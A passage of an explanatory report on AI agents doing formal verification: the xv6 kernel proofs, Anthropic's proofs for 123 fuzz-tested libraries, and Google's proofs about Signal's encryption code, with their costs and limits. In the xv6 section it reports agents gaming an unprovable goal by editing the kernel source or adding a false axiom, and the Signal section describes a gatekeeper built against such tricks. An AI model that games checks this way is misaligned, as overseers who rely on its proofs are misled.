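The middle line becomes three instructions: load the number, add one, store the result. Without the lock, both cores could load 5 and both store 6, losing an increment. The agents used concurrent separation logic, in which a proof may use a piece of memory only if it owns that piece, and two proofs can't own the same piece at once. While the lock is free, it owns `count`. Acquiring the lock passes ownership to the caller, which must return it on release. The proof of the middle line therefore doesn't have to account for the other cores. If every part of the system follows these rules, a general theorem combines the separate proofs into one that holds for every possible order of events.

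Combining the proofs also exposes mistakes in the specifications of individual functions. xv6 had two ways of printing to the console, one for the kernel's messages and one for other programs. The agents proved each correct, but the proofs could not be combined because both required ownership of the same serial port. The conflict came from a real bug. Printing both ways at once could overflow the port's buffer.

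### The "echo hello world" theorem

The project contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, far more than anyone could review. Rocq checks the proofs, so people mainly need to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. In its simplest form, the theorem covers a user who types `echo hello world`. The console must then show "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages.

This simple statement depends on a lot of code. The disk must still hold the right programs after any number of restarts. The first program must start exactly one command shell, the shell must read the command correctly, and the kernel must load and run `echo`. If the specification for any of these steps were too weak, the agents could not prove the final theorem, so people can spend less time checking those specifications.

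By October the theorem also covered writing to files, chains of commands, and unverified programs running in a sandbox. If a user types a command that overwrites the shell, the theorem still holds, but from then on it guarantees only the safety of the kernel, not what appears on the console.

The October theorem is still fairly long, since its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 0.3% of the project. Of these, 1,591 describe what the console may show, and nearly all the rest describe memory and devices. The official processor model adds another 21,212 lines.

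Mistakes in this part can make a correct proof worthless. Near the end of the kernel work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away the notes from finished projects. The agent replied that crash safety was not finished. The theorem assumed that the computer received a fresh disk at every restart, so it did not cover whether files survived a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

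The hardware model can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, using 77 small test programs, and found 35 discrepancies. The first version of the model they published, in September, had no separate instruction cache, the fast memory where a core keeps copies of instructions. A real core has this cache, so it can run leftover instructions from an earlier program unless the kernel clears them, and xv6 didn't. The September proof could not have revealed this bug because the bug could not occur in the model.

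### What the people did and what the agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, such as "finish the consoleintr proof". The longer prompts mostly conveyed design decisions. Agents wrote nearly 1.27 million lines of specifications and proofs, and software tools generated the rest. Up to eight sessions ran at once, and all sessions together were active for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. These figures leave out about 9% of the sessions, whose logs Claude Code had automatically deleted.

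The agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing abstractions. In the file system, they described the effect of every function in terms of raw disk blocks, until the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The agents could finish only after the researchers made them introduce abstractions for files, directories and directory trees. People also had to decide which part of the kernel owned which piece of shared memory.

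Without such guidance, agents sometimes added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame their own instructions, because in each case they had not fully understood the problem they were setting. They would stop the agent, throw away its work and write a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. Once, after an agent had made no progress for about two days, they had two other agents review its design. The agents passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then completed the proof in about two hours.

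Agents also tried to get around a statement they could not prove. One changed the xv6 source code to make its proof work, and another added the missing fact as an axiom. An automatic report of all axioms revealed the added axiom. The statement was false because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel.

### The bugs

The project uncovered 13 bugs.

| Where | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| File system | Deleting one file while creating another could make a file record unusable until the next restart |
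| File system | Using a deleted directory could crash the kernel |
| File system | Too many links to one file could overflow a counter and crash the kernel |
| File system | After a failed write, a file could show some new data and later go back to the old |
| Scheduler | A core could go to sleep although a program was ready to run |
| Starting programs | A core could run leftover instructions from an earlier program |
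| Processes | The kernel changed a process's parent without holding the right lock |
| Processes | A request to stop process 0 would stop some future process instead |
| Console | Two kinds of output could overflow the serial port's buffer |
| Start-up | The kernel did not switch on a hardware feature it needed |
| `grep`, a search program | A line of 1,023 or more bytes silently ended the search |
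| Official RISC-V model | One core could restore a memory mapping that another had removed |
| Translation of that model into Lean | The translated model carried out steps it should have skipped |

Some of these bugs would be hard to find by testing. xv6's developers had run it only on an emulator that switches on the missing hardware feature by default, so the start-up code always worked. The RISC-V model's developers agreed that the error in their model was real.

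If the goal is only to find bugs, testing with AI may be much cheaper. Baccala (2026) reports in *Debugging a Microkernel with AI Agents* that Claude Code took less than a week to find and fix seven bugs in the GNU Mach kernel, on a subscription costing $100 a month. But those bugs were easier to notice, because the kernel was failing 10 of its 11 tests, and Baccala's tests can't rule out further bugs.

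### Human effort per line

Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report how many hours they worked. If both had worked full-time on all 102 days, the project would have taken 204 person-days, or about 0.03 person-days per line of kernel code. seL4's proof took about 0.5 per line, including the work on general tools, so xv6 needed at most about a sixteenth of the human effort per line. The gap is probably larger, because the 102 days include proofs about programs that run on the kernel. The work in the paper's first version, which covered only the kernel, took 77 days.

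The ratio is rough because the two proofs differ. seL4's main theorem covers everything a kernel call may do, while xv6's covers safety and the console output of certain commands. But the xv6 proof covers multiple cores and devices that write directly to memory, and the seL4 proof covers neither. The seL4 team designed its kernel with verification in mind and had to build many of its own tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from Rocq, an established separation logic called Iris, and the official processor model.

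They also knew the subject unusually well. They had worked on verified file systems since at least 2015, and their plan for xv6's file system follows one they had helped develop in 2019. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and a description of an older version, reproduced by RepoMind, lists Zeldovich as a contributor. Some of the saving may therefore come from their experience rather than AI.

### What the subscriptions hide

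The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000 in total, and rented servers cost an additional, unstated amount. The US National Science Foundation supported the work, as did gifts from Amazon and Google. xv6 is a teaching system, so none of this money was spent to avoid losses from its failure.

The subscriptions charged a flat fee, but many companies pay by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The surviving logs record 235.3 million tokens of output and 174.3 billion of input. The input is so large because the model takes in its working context again for each message it writes, about 356,000 tokens on average. Nearly all of the input, 171.8 billion tokens, was text the system had already processed and cached, which is cheaper than new input.

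The table shows what the same tokens would have cost at published prices if a single model had done all the work. The Fable 5 prices come from Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, and the others from Anthropic's *Pricing* as it stood in early October.

| Model | Cached input | Other input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $171,800 | $25,000 | $11,800 | $209,000 |
| Opus 5 | $85,900 | $12,500 | $5,900 | $104,000 |
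| Fable 5.1 | $43,000 | $25,000 | $11,800 | $80,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $34,400 | $10,000 | $4,700 | $49,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $34,400 | $5,000 | $2,400 | $42,000 |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable to direct large changes and Opus or Sonnet for smaller tasks, but they don't say which versions they used or how much they used each model. The real figure is probably within this range, which is 14 to 70 times what they paid. The totals are slightly low because they leave out some missing logs and the extra cost of storing text in the cache.

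Even at these prices, proof by AI is much cheaper than seL4's proof. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 accounts, two people working full-time for 102 days would cost about $129,000. Adding the tokens gives $26 to $51 per line of xv6, compared with about $320 for seL4. Professors cost more than that annual rate, but the two researchers probably did not work full-time on xv6. At the top of the range, the tokens would cost more than the people. The tokens' share of the cost could fall quickly, since Fable 5.1's lower price for cached input accounts for the whole difference between the two Fable rows.

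### Repairing the proofs after a change

A small edit to the kernel's source can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled code, and every proof that refers to one of them then needs repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to make these repairs after every recompilation.

During the project, the researchers updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and they have measurements for 25 of these updates. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and required two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check that changed a specification. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' active time. Three updates to the official processor model took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours.

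These are some of the best measurements of proof maintenance by AI, but most come from small edits. The changes to seL4 that took a lot of work were those that disturbed its invariants. Changing existing specifications was also the slowest part of the xv6 project. Agents had more trouble revising old proofs than writing new ones, and sometimes went back to the old design. It is unknown how long agents would take to add a major feature to xv6 and prove it correct.

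The proofs may also be hard for people to take over. Human experts like general commands that search for a proof, because they save typing and often still work after small changes. The agents instead spelled out many steps individually, since Rocq can check those faster. This is one reason the proof has about 109 lines of kernel-specific specification and proof for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. An organization that adopts proofs like these will probably need AI to maintain them.

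### From Rocq to Lean

After finishing the Rocq work, the researchers asked an agent to translate all of it into Lean. They report that this needed some supervision, but far less than the original work. The Lean version has about half as many lines and takes about a fifth of the time to check. Translating the work also exposed the bug in the Lean translation of the processor model.

For human teams, changing proof assistants can mean rewriting years of work, so an early choice is hard to reverse. If agents can translate the proofs, a company could worry less about which tool it picks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report how many hours the translation took or what it cost, so the saving is unclear.

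### Which specialists the agents replaced

When one of the two researchers switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, except that everything ran faster. They talked with the agents about ownership, invariants and layers of the file system, and hardly ever about the proof language. The agents wrote and repaired the proof scripts, a job that once took people years to learn.

The researchers still had to design the proof. They had to notice that a specification described disk blocks instead of files, or that an agent had spent three days on a hopeless plan. A team that couldn't spot such problems might still succeed by trial and error, since each failed attempt is cheap, but it could also spend a lot on tokens without knowing why the proof never finishes.

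Another project had a similar division of labour. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to verify the method Isabelle uses to decide which type labels to print. They obtained three machine-checked versions without writing any Isabelle code, and they say the model amplified the work of experts. They too were specialists, and they reviewed the drafts and suggested a more general approach. Neither project tested whether ordinary software engineers could do the same, so a company without such experts can't assume its costs would be similar.

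## 123 open-source libraries: proofs produced in bulk by Claude

For xv6, two specialists had to work out what each part of a kernel should do. A larger project avoided most of that work by taking its specifications from tests other people had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, software that other programs build on. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and the paper's fifteen authors include Nickolai Zeldovich of the xv6 project.

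### Turning a test into a specification

All 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing open-source software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it fail. Each test already specifies which function to call and how to turn raw bytes into the function's arguments. Some tests also contain assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point. A typical assertion is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original.

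A passing fuzz test shows only that a library did not fail on the inputs tried. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The property has the same form for every library, so nobody had to write a new specification for each one.

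### One target, from test to proof

An invented example shows how this works. The function below reads data whose first four bytes give the number of bytes that follow.

```
parse(data, size):
    if size < 4 then return error
    n := first four bytes of data, read as a number
    if n + 4 > size then return error
    for i from 0 to n - 1:
        process data[4 + i]

fuzz test:  call parse on the generated input
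```

The engineers compile the test and the library into one program, which the specification requires to exit normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude then has to show, among other things, that the loop never reads past the end of the data, so 4 + i must always be less than size. Because i is less than n, it would be enough to know that n + 4 is at most size, which the second check seems to guarantee.

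But suppose the program stores these numbers in 32 bits. A sum above 4,294,967,295 then starts again from 0. If n is 4,294,967,295, the program computes n + 4 as 3, the check passes, and the loop runs far past the end of the data. Only the four largest values of n cause this, so a purely random test would hit one of them about once in a billion tries, though real fuzz tests try extreme values more often and would do better. The proof can't be completed while any of these four values causes the error, however rare they are.

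A proof can get stuck because the code is wrong or because Claude missed an invariant. In this example, the stuck case describes a bad input, so Claude can create that input, run the program on it and confirm the crash. The fix is to check whether n is greater than size − 4, which cannot be negative because size is at least 4. After recompiling, Claude proves the new version, and Rocq's proof checker accepts the proof. The theorem then holds only for the repaired library, not for the copies people have already installed.

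In the real libraries, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One of these bugs, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, is now listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-56132.

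### How much Claude proved

The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, about two per library, and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, roughly 300 times the length of seL4's proofs in 2017.

The finished proofs cannot total a billion lines, the figure some commentators give. OpenNET puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines. At that length, proofs for all 239 entry points would total 143 million lines, reasonably close to 180 million. A billion lines would mean more than four million per entry point, so that figure would have to include something else, such as discarded attempts.

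The 239 proofs leave out the targets Claude failed to prove, so they don't give a success rate. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and has invited others to check the results. Leaving out the proofs of patched libraries may be a precaution, since those proofs could point attackers to bugs in versions people still use.

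### Which program the theorem describes

Each theorem is about a program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a single thread (one sequence of instructions running at a time), a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux in place of the real one. It covers only the code that the fuzz test can reach. If a library has fifty functions and the test calls three, any function that those three don't call, directly or indirectly, could still crash on its first use. The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by threads interfering with one another or by faulty hardware.

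Most users run these libraries in a different setup from the one the proofs cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the libraries mostly run on x86 or ARM processors. They also usually rely on glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which programs load when they start. The proofs cover programs that instead have a built-in copy of musl, a simpler C library.

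The difference affects how hard the proofs are. Leip compares two versions of the function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The glibc version that Leip's team faced has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimized it for a particular kind of x86 processor. A simple C program with glibc on x86 also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts.

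Fixes to a library's source code help users on every processor. The RISC-V proofs help x86 users less, because the x86 version contains different instructions and may contain different bugs. A proof is still good evidence that the shared source code is sound, and much stronger evidence than a clean fuzz test.

Leip works for Zellic, a security firm, and credits Anthropic and Theorem with significant progress. Zellic and its partner V12 began a project of their own in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October. They used AI models with expert guidance to prove a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc built in. That program also has only one thread, and the proof assumes a specific processor model. Much of the work, such as modelling the processor, has to be done only once, so later programs should cost less to verify.

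### Who chose the property

The people who wrote the fuzz tests chose which functions to call and what to assert. Anthropic and Theorem chose the rest, including the 64 MB limit. The property is convenient because nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash, but it is weak. A parser that discarded its input and exited would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the result.

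The property therefore misses many logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs did expose some logic bugs, according to OpenNET, but a completed proof does not rule out others.

Claude could also suggest stronger properties. In an earlier project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read function names and documentation, infer what should be true, and test it. The agent produced 984 bug reports. Of the 50 the researchers first reviewed, 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, so current models probably do better.

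One of the mistakes would be hard to avoid even with a perfect prover. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, so it reported a bug in a function that gave other days for some years in the Julian calendar. The library's maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. Maaz and colleagues conclude that only the maintainers can choose the right property when code depends on an unstated assumption.

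Three weeks before Anthropic published its study, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck had already moved to specifications and models, as Kleppmann had expected. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but the 123 libraries support their argument. The project could move quickly because its specifications already existed as fuzz tests. For software without good fuzz tests, someone would have to write the specifications first, and many programs have requirements that are much harder to express than "does not crash".

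### Two stronger theorems

The study also includes two examples with more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the public standard RFC 1950, which defines the format of the compressed data, including a checksum for detecting damage. A program that ignored its input would fail this specification. The standard dates from 1996 and many programs follow it, so its requirements don't depend on what one library does.

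In the other example, Claude wrote both the program and the proof. The program, written in Rust, runs a subset of Python, and Claude used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could be wrong, so the team compared the new program with CPython, the software that runs almost all Python code. Their results matched on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 differences as known edge cases. AWS had used the same kind of comparison to find gaps in the specification of its authorization engine.

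*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a different approach to Python, in which Opus 5.5 agents translated functions from CPython into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against CPython itself on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and about 16% of CPython was covered. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

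Andrews and Zhang's 4,071 functions took 613,318 lines of Lean, about as many as Claude needed for one typical program in Anthropic's study. The theorems differ, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency, but it suggests how much extra text binary-level verification can require. But binary-level proofs apply directly to the program that runs, while only tests connect the Lean copies to CPython.

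### What a proof costs

A proof in Anthropic's study could take more than 100 million tokens. The cost depends heavily on which tokens that figure includes, because Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens but only $0.20 per million cached input tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). The table gives the cost of one proof under three assumptions, using the xv6 project's mix of tokens where the cost depends on the mix.

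| What the 100 million tokens include | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output, in the same mix as for xv6 | $60 | $28 |
| Output only, with input ignored | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Output only, plus the cost of input in the same ratio as for xv6 | $44,000 | $21,000 |

The estimate in the first row is probably too low, because it leaves only about 135,000 output tokens, far too few to write 600,000 lines unless other software generated most of them. The xv6 agents used about 185 output tokens per line of finished specification and proof. At that rate, 600,000 lines would take 111 million output tokens, which is consistent with the other two rows. Several thousand dollars per proof is therefore a reasonable guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten. At $2,000 to $21,000 each, all 239 proofs would have cost between $0.5 million and $5 million at list prices, not counting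 failed attempts.

People's time probably added less to the cost. If all fifteen authors had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent about 1.3 person-days per entry point. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 accounts, that comes to about $800 per entry point, although their time surely cost more. The estimate excludes any earlier work on the tools and models.

The top figure for Opus 5.5, $21,000, is still low compared with the cost of human proof work. At the same rate, it would pay for less than two months of one person's time, whereas seL4's proofs took about 11 person-years.

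Proving the same targets also costs less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months earlier. If both models used the same number of tokens, the lower prices would cut the cost by 20% to 53%, depending on the row of the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical workloads at 40%, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens. Proofs may benefit more than most work because the price of cached input fell by 60%. Anthropic attributes most of the cost of agents' work to cached input, according to Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

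### Who looks after the proofs

As with xv6, a new release changes the compiled code, so someone has to repair the proof or accept that it describes an old version. The repairs may not cost much. In the xv6 project, an average update took less than a thousandth of the agents' total working time. If the same were true here, repairing a $21,000 proof after a small release would cost less than $21, though a major redesign would cost more.

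Finding someone to take responsibility for the proofs is a harder problem. Each time a proof breaks, that person has to run the agent and find out whether the cause is a bug, a harmless change or a limit of the model. The maintainers know the library best, but many of them are volunteers, and few could understand 600,000 lines of Rocq. They could leave the proofs to an AI agent, but they would still have to review its patches and decide whether a changed property was acceptable.

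OSS-Fuzz is a possible model, since Google runs the fuzz tests for the projects for free. Theorem has likewise offered to verify open-source projects for free. The offer shows that Theorem expects to gain something from the work, perhaps publicity or experience it can later sell, but not that maintainers would pay. Most maintainers give their software away and lose little money when it crashes inside someone else's product. Companies that use the library have more to lose, but each benefits if another pays, so each has a reason to wait.

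Maintainers are offered the proofs for free but need time to deal with them, so a maintainer who turns one down probably has a reason other than price. If many accept, that will show that they think the proofs are worth the effort, but not that anyone would pay for the tokens.

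## Signal's encryption code: people write the specification, AI proves it

A fuzz test can't check whether a conversation stays private, because a program that leaks a message doesn't crash. So to verify part of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app, researchers at Google had to specify what privacy means. According to de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026), more than 100 million people rely on Signal.

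*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved several security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. The theorems are about compiled machine code, as with xv6 and the 123 libraries. Earlier work usually covered only a protocol's design, and the paper describes these theorems as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

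### The four parts of AlphaProof Code

AlphaProof Code combines an agent that helps people write specifications, a model of the processor, a team of proving agents and a gatekeeper.

A specification starts as a security goal in ordinary language, such as "someone who steals a key today can't decrypt last week's messages". The researchers worked with AI models to express each goal in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Such theorems need carefully worded exceptions. An attacker who has stolen the key to a message can read that message, so the theorem has to exclude it. But if the exception covered every message in any conversation where a key had ever leaked, the agents could prove the theorem for a program that exposed all the old messages.

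The processor model defines what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. It covers AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design used in nearly all recent phones. The proofs about the 123 libraries cover programs for RISC-V, so Google's proofs are closer to the code people run.

The proving agents run on Google's Gemini Carbon model. They work without human guidance, and the researchers wrote none of the proof by hand, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

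The gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms it against the specification that people approved. Without it, an agent could weaken the theorem or add a false axiom, as agents tried to do in the xv6 and TLA+ projects. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes similar safeguards in CryptoProver, a system that verifies Rust code with Verus. People give it the top-level specifications and a fixed library of trusted facts, and its agent writes the internal specifications and the proofs. Once it has those inputs, CryptoProver can verify a library in hours.

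### What the agents proved about Signal

Two people who start a Signal chat first need a shared secret. The handshake that creates it, called PQXDH, combines a conventional algorithm with one designed to resist future quantum computers. A second procedure, the Triple Ratchet, then changes the key for every message. A much simplified ratchet looks like this:

```
for each message:
    message key := f(chain key)
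    chain key   := g(chain key)        and erase the old chain key

from time to time:
    chain key   := h(chain key, fresh shared secret)
```

The functions f, g and h are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker who steals the chain key after the tenth message can compute the key to the eleventh but not the keys to the first ten. This protection of earlier messages is called forward secrecy. When the two phones mix in a fresh secret, an attacker who is only listening also loses access to later messages, which is called post-compromise security. The theorem does not cover this second protection against an attacker who actively interferes at that moment and could substitute their own secret.

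These rules protect users only if the program follows them. A program that kept the old chain key in its saved state would still deliver every message correctly, so ordinary tests would probably miss the mistake.

The proofs also cover the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means that an attacker cannot impersonate either person. They assume an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers and may also steal long-term keys or everything one side has stored.

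Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of model. The symbolic model assumes that encryption is perfect, so only someone with the right key can read a message. This makes it possible to reason about every combination of messages an attacker might send, but theorems in this model don't show how well the actual bytes hide a secret. The agents used this model to prove that the handshake stays secret even against a future quantum computer. In the computational model, the attacker is a program with limited computing power. The theorems in this model show, roughly, that anyone who could break Signal's protection could also break one of the standard algorithms it uses. They apply only to attackers with conventional computers.

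The agents proved less about SPQR, the post-quantum half of the ratchet. Signal added SPQR to restore secrecy after a break-in by someone with a quantum computer, but the agents proved only that adding it does no harm to the older ratchet.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs cover a small Linux command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one chats and exchange messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Signal's Android and iPhone apps are different programs. The researchers expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged (VPNLab.io, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, 2026). They have left group chats for future work.

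The largest assumption behind the theorems is that the underlying cryptographic functions, such as the ciphers, meet their specifications and that nobody can break the algorithms. A bug in one of these functions could therefore expose messages without contradicting any theorem. Other projects have begun to verify such functions. CryptoProver's agents proved that a widely available Rust version of the ChaCha20 cipher follows its public standard, but the proof covers only the portable code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

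The proof also doesn't cover key generation. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read everything. The proof assumes that both people already have each other's correct identity keys, so it doesn't cover first contact, when an impostor could pose as one of them. It doesn't rule out leaks through timing or power use either.

These limits are reasonable, and the researchers list them openly. But a user who reads that AI has proved Signal secure would probably not guess that the proof doesn't cover how the keys are created.

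### Two old bugs

To check that the specification could distinguish secure code from insecure code, the team put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into an isolated copy of the code. AlphaProof Code proved that both versions were insecure, because each violated one of the symbolic theorems. That is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had missed an argument.

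The test shows that the specification rules out these two bugs, which the team knew about beforehand, but not how many others it would miss. A harder test would be to have outside programmers plant bugs without seeing the specification, and then count how many the theorems exclude.

Proved code can still contain mistakes. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK and proved it correct. One program that passed every proof obligation contained a transposed key derivation, an error in the step that turns shared secrets into encryption keys. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography also passed, although it worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. A cryptographer who read the specifications might have noticed either problem, but the prover could not detect them.

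### The cost of reading 26,000 lines

Five people completed the proof work in four weeks, or about 100 person-days if all worked full-time. The paper has nine authors, so other people also contributed. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, roughly four times the size of the xv6 project in Rocq.

Google DeepMind has also published a lower number, "over three million lines", in the search-engine summary built into its web announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). The announcement itself gives over six million, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). The summary may repeat an earlier count or leave out part of the proofs. The difference has little effect on how much work people have to do, because they don't have to read the proofs.

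People have to read the 26,000 lines of trusted text, which consist of about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and 8,000 lines of processor model. The table shows the estimated cost of one careful reading at three assumed speeds. The estimates are based on eight-hour days, 220 working days a year and the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 accounts.

| Assumed reading speed | Working days | Cost | Cost without the processor model |
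|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour | 33 | $21,000 | $14,000 |
| 50 lines an hour | 65 | $41,000 | $28,000 |
| 20 lines an hour | 163 | $103,000 | $71,000 |

At the middle speed, a reviewer spends a little over a minute on each line. That is a guess, though it seems reasonable for definitions where one misplaced exception can ruin a theorem. People who understand both cryptography and Lean are rare and probably charge more than the seL4 rate, and a second reviewer would double the cost.

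At 50 lines an hour, the reading would take 65 days, compared with 100 person-days for the proof work. For seL4, writing the two specifications took about 4% of the combined specification and proof effort. AI has removed most of the proof work, so reading is now much of the work left for people.

EconoTimes adds that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. VPNLab.io takes this to mean 1% of the proofs, but that would be 65,000 lines, or 163 days of reading at the same speed. Either the reviewers skimmed those lines or the 1% refers to something smaller.

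The computing may have cost more than the labor. If each line of proof used as many tokens as in the xv6 project, the computing would have cost about $250,000 at the list prices of Opus 5.5. The 100 person-days of labor come to about $63,000. Google ran its own model, so its actual computing cost could be very different.

A later project could avoid some of the reading. Any team that verifies AArch64 programs could reuse the processor model and test it against real chips, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with theirs. After a new release of libsignal, reviewers would need to read only the parts of the specification that had changed. Signal's security goals should change much less often than its code.

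### What Signal contributed

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German article produced with AI assistance, reports that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Kret knows the code well, but this endorsement doesn't commit Signal to maintaining the proofs.

Signal's engineers do maintain and extend some earlier proofs as part of their normal work. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes these proofs, which are about the core of the SPQR code, which Cryspen helped develop. They run automatically whenever the code changes and warn the engineers if a change could, for example, make the program crash. They cover much simpler properties than forward secrecy, so they don't show that the same engineers could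 maintain 18,000 lines of cryptographic definitions.

### Signal Shot

In April 2026, seven months before Google's announcement, the Beneficial AI Foundation launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the same software. The MIT professor Max Tegmark and the Tufts researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the foundation, which launched the project with Signal and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The project aims to prove that Signal's protocol is secure both as a design and in real-world code, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes the goal more broadly, as verifying the protocol and the Signal app.

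Signal Shot brings together several organisations, whereas Google used a single small team. Cryspen intends to contribute tools and expertise and to work with the developers of Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* reports that the foundation is funding the work and that the company, which has used Aeneas on other cryptographic libraries, plans to take part. Coordinating so many groups takes time, but more people end up understanding the result.

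*Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a plan to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and then use AI to prove theorems about the translation. Engineers should find these theorems easier to relate to the code they write than theorems about binaries, and the proofs don't depend on a particular processor. But people have to trust both the translation and the Rust compiler. Google's binary-level verification avoids this, though its proofs will need repair more often.

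In slides from the project's launch workshop, Tegmark (2026) describes the first stage as modelling the protocols and the attacker and stating the security properties. The protocols include PQXDH, the older Double Ratchet and SPQR. Google's agents have since proved theorems about much of the same material. Google has published its specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot could build on them. SPQR's post-quantum recovery is an obvious gap to fill.

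It may also be worth having a second team write a specification without looking at Google's. Two teams that define forward secrecy separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Since both would work in Lean, they could then try to prove that their definitions are equivalent. Wherever the proof failed, someone would have to find out which definition was wrong. This would cost more than having two people read one specification, but it could expose an omission that both readers had missed.

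### Who should hold the specification

Google's machine-code theorems describe one version of libsignal, 0.105.4. When Signal releases a new version, someone has to decide how to handle any theorem that no longer holds. That person needs authority over the specification, because they may have to fix the code, delay the release or promise users less.

Signal's own engineers are the natural choice to write the specification, because they know what each new feature is supposed to protect and can change the code and its specification together. But they also have releases to finish. If they were in a hurry, they could add an exception to a theorem, and few users would notice.

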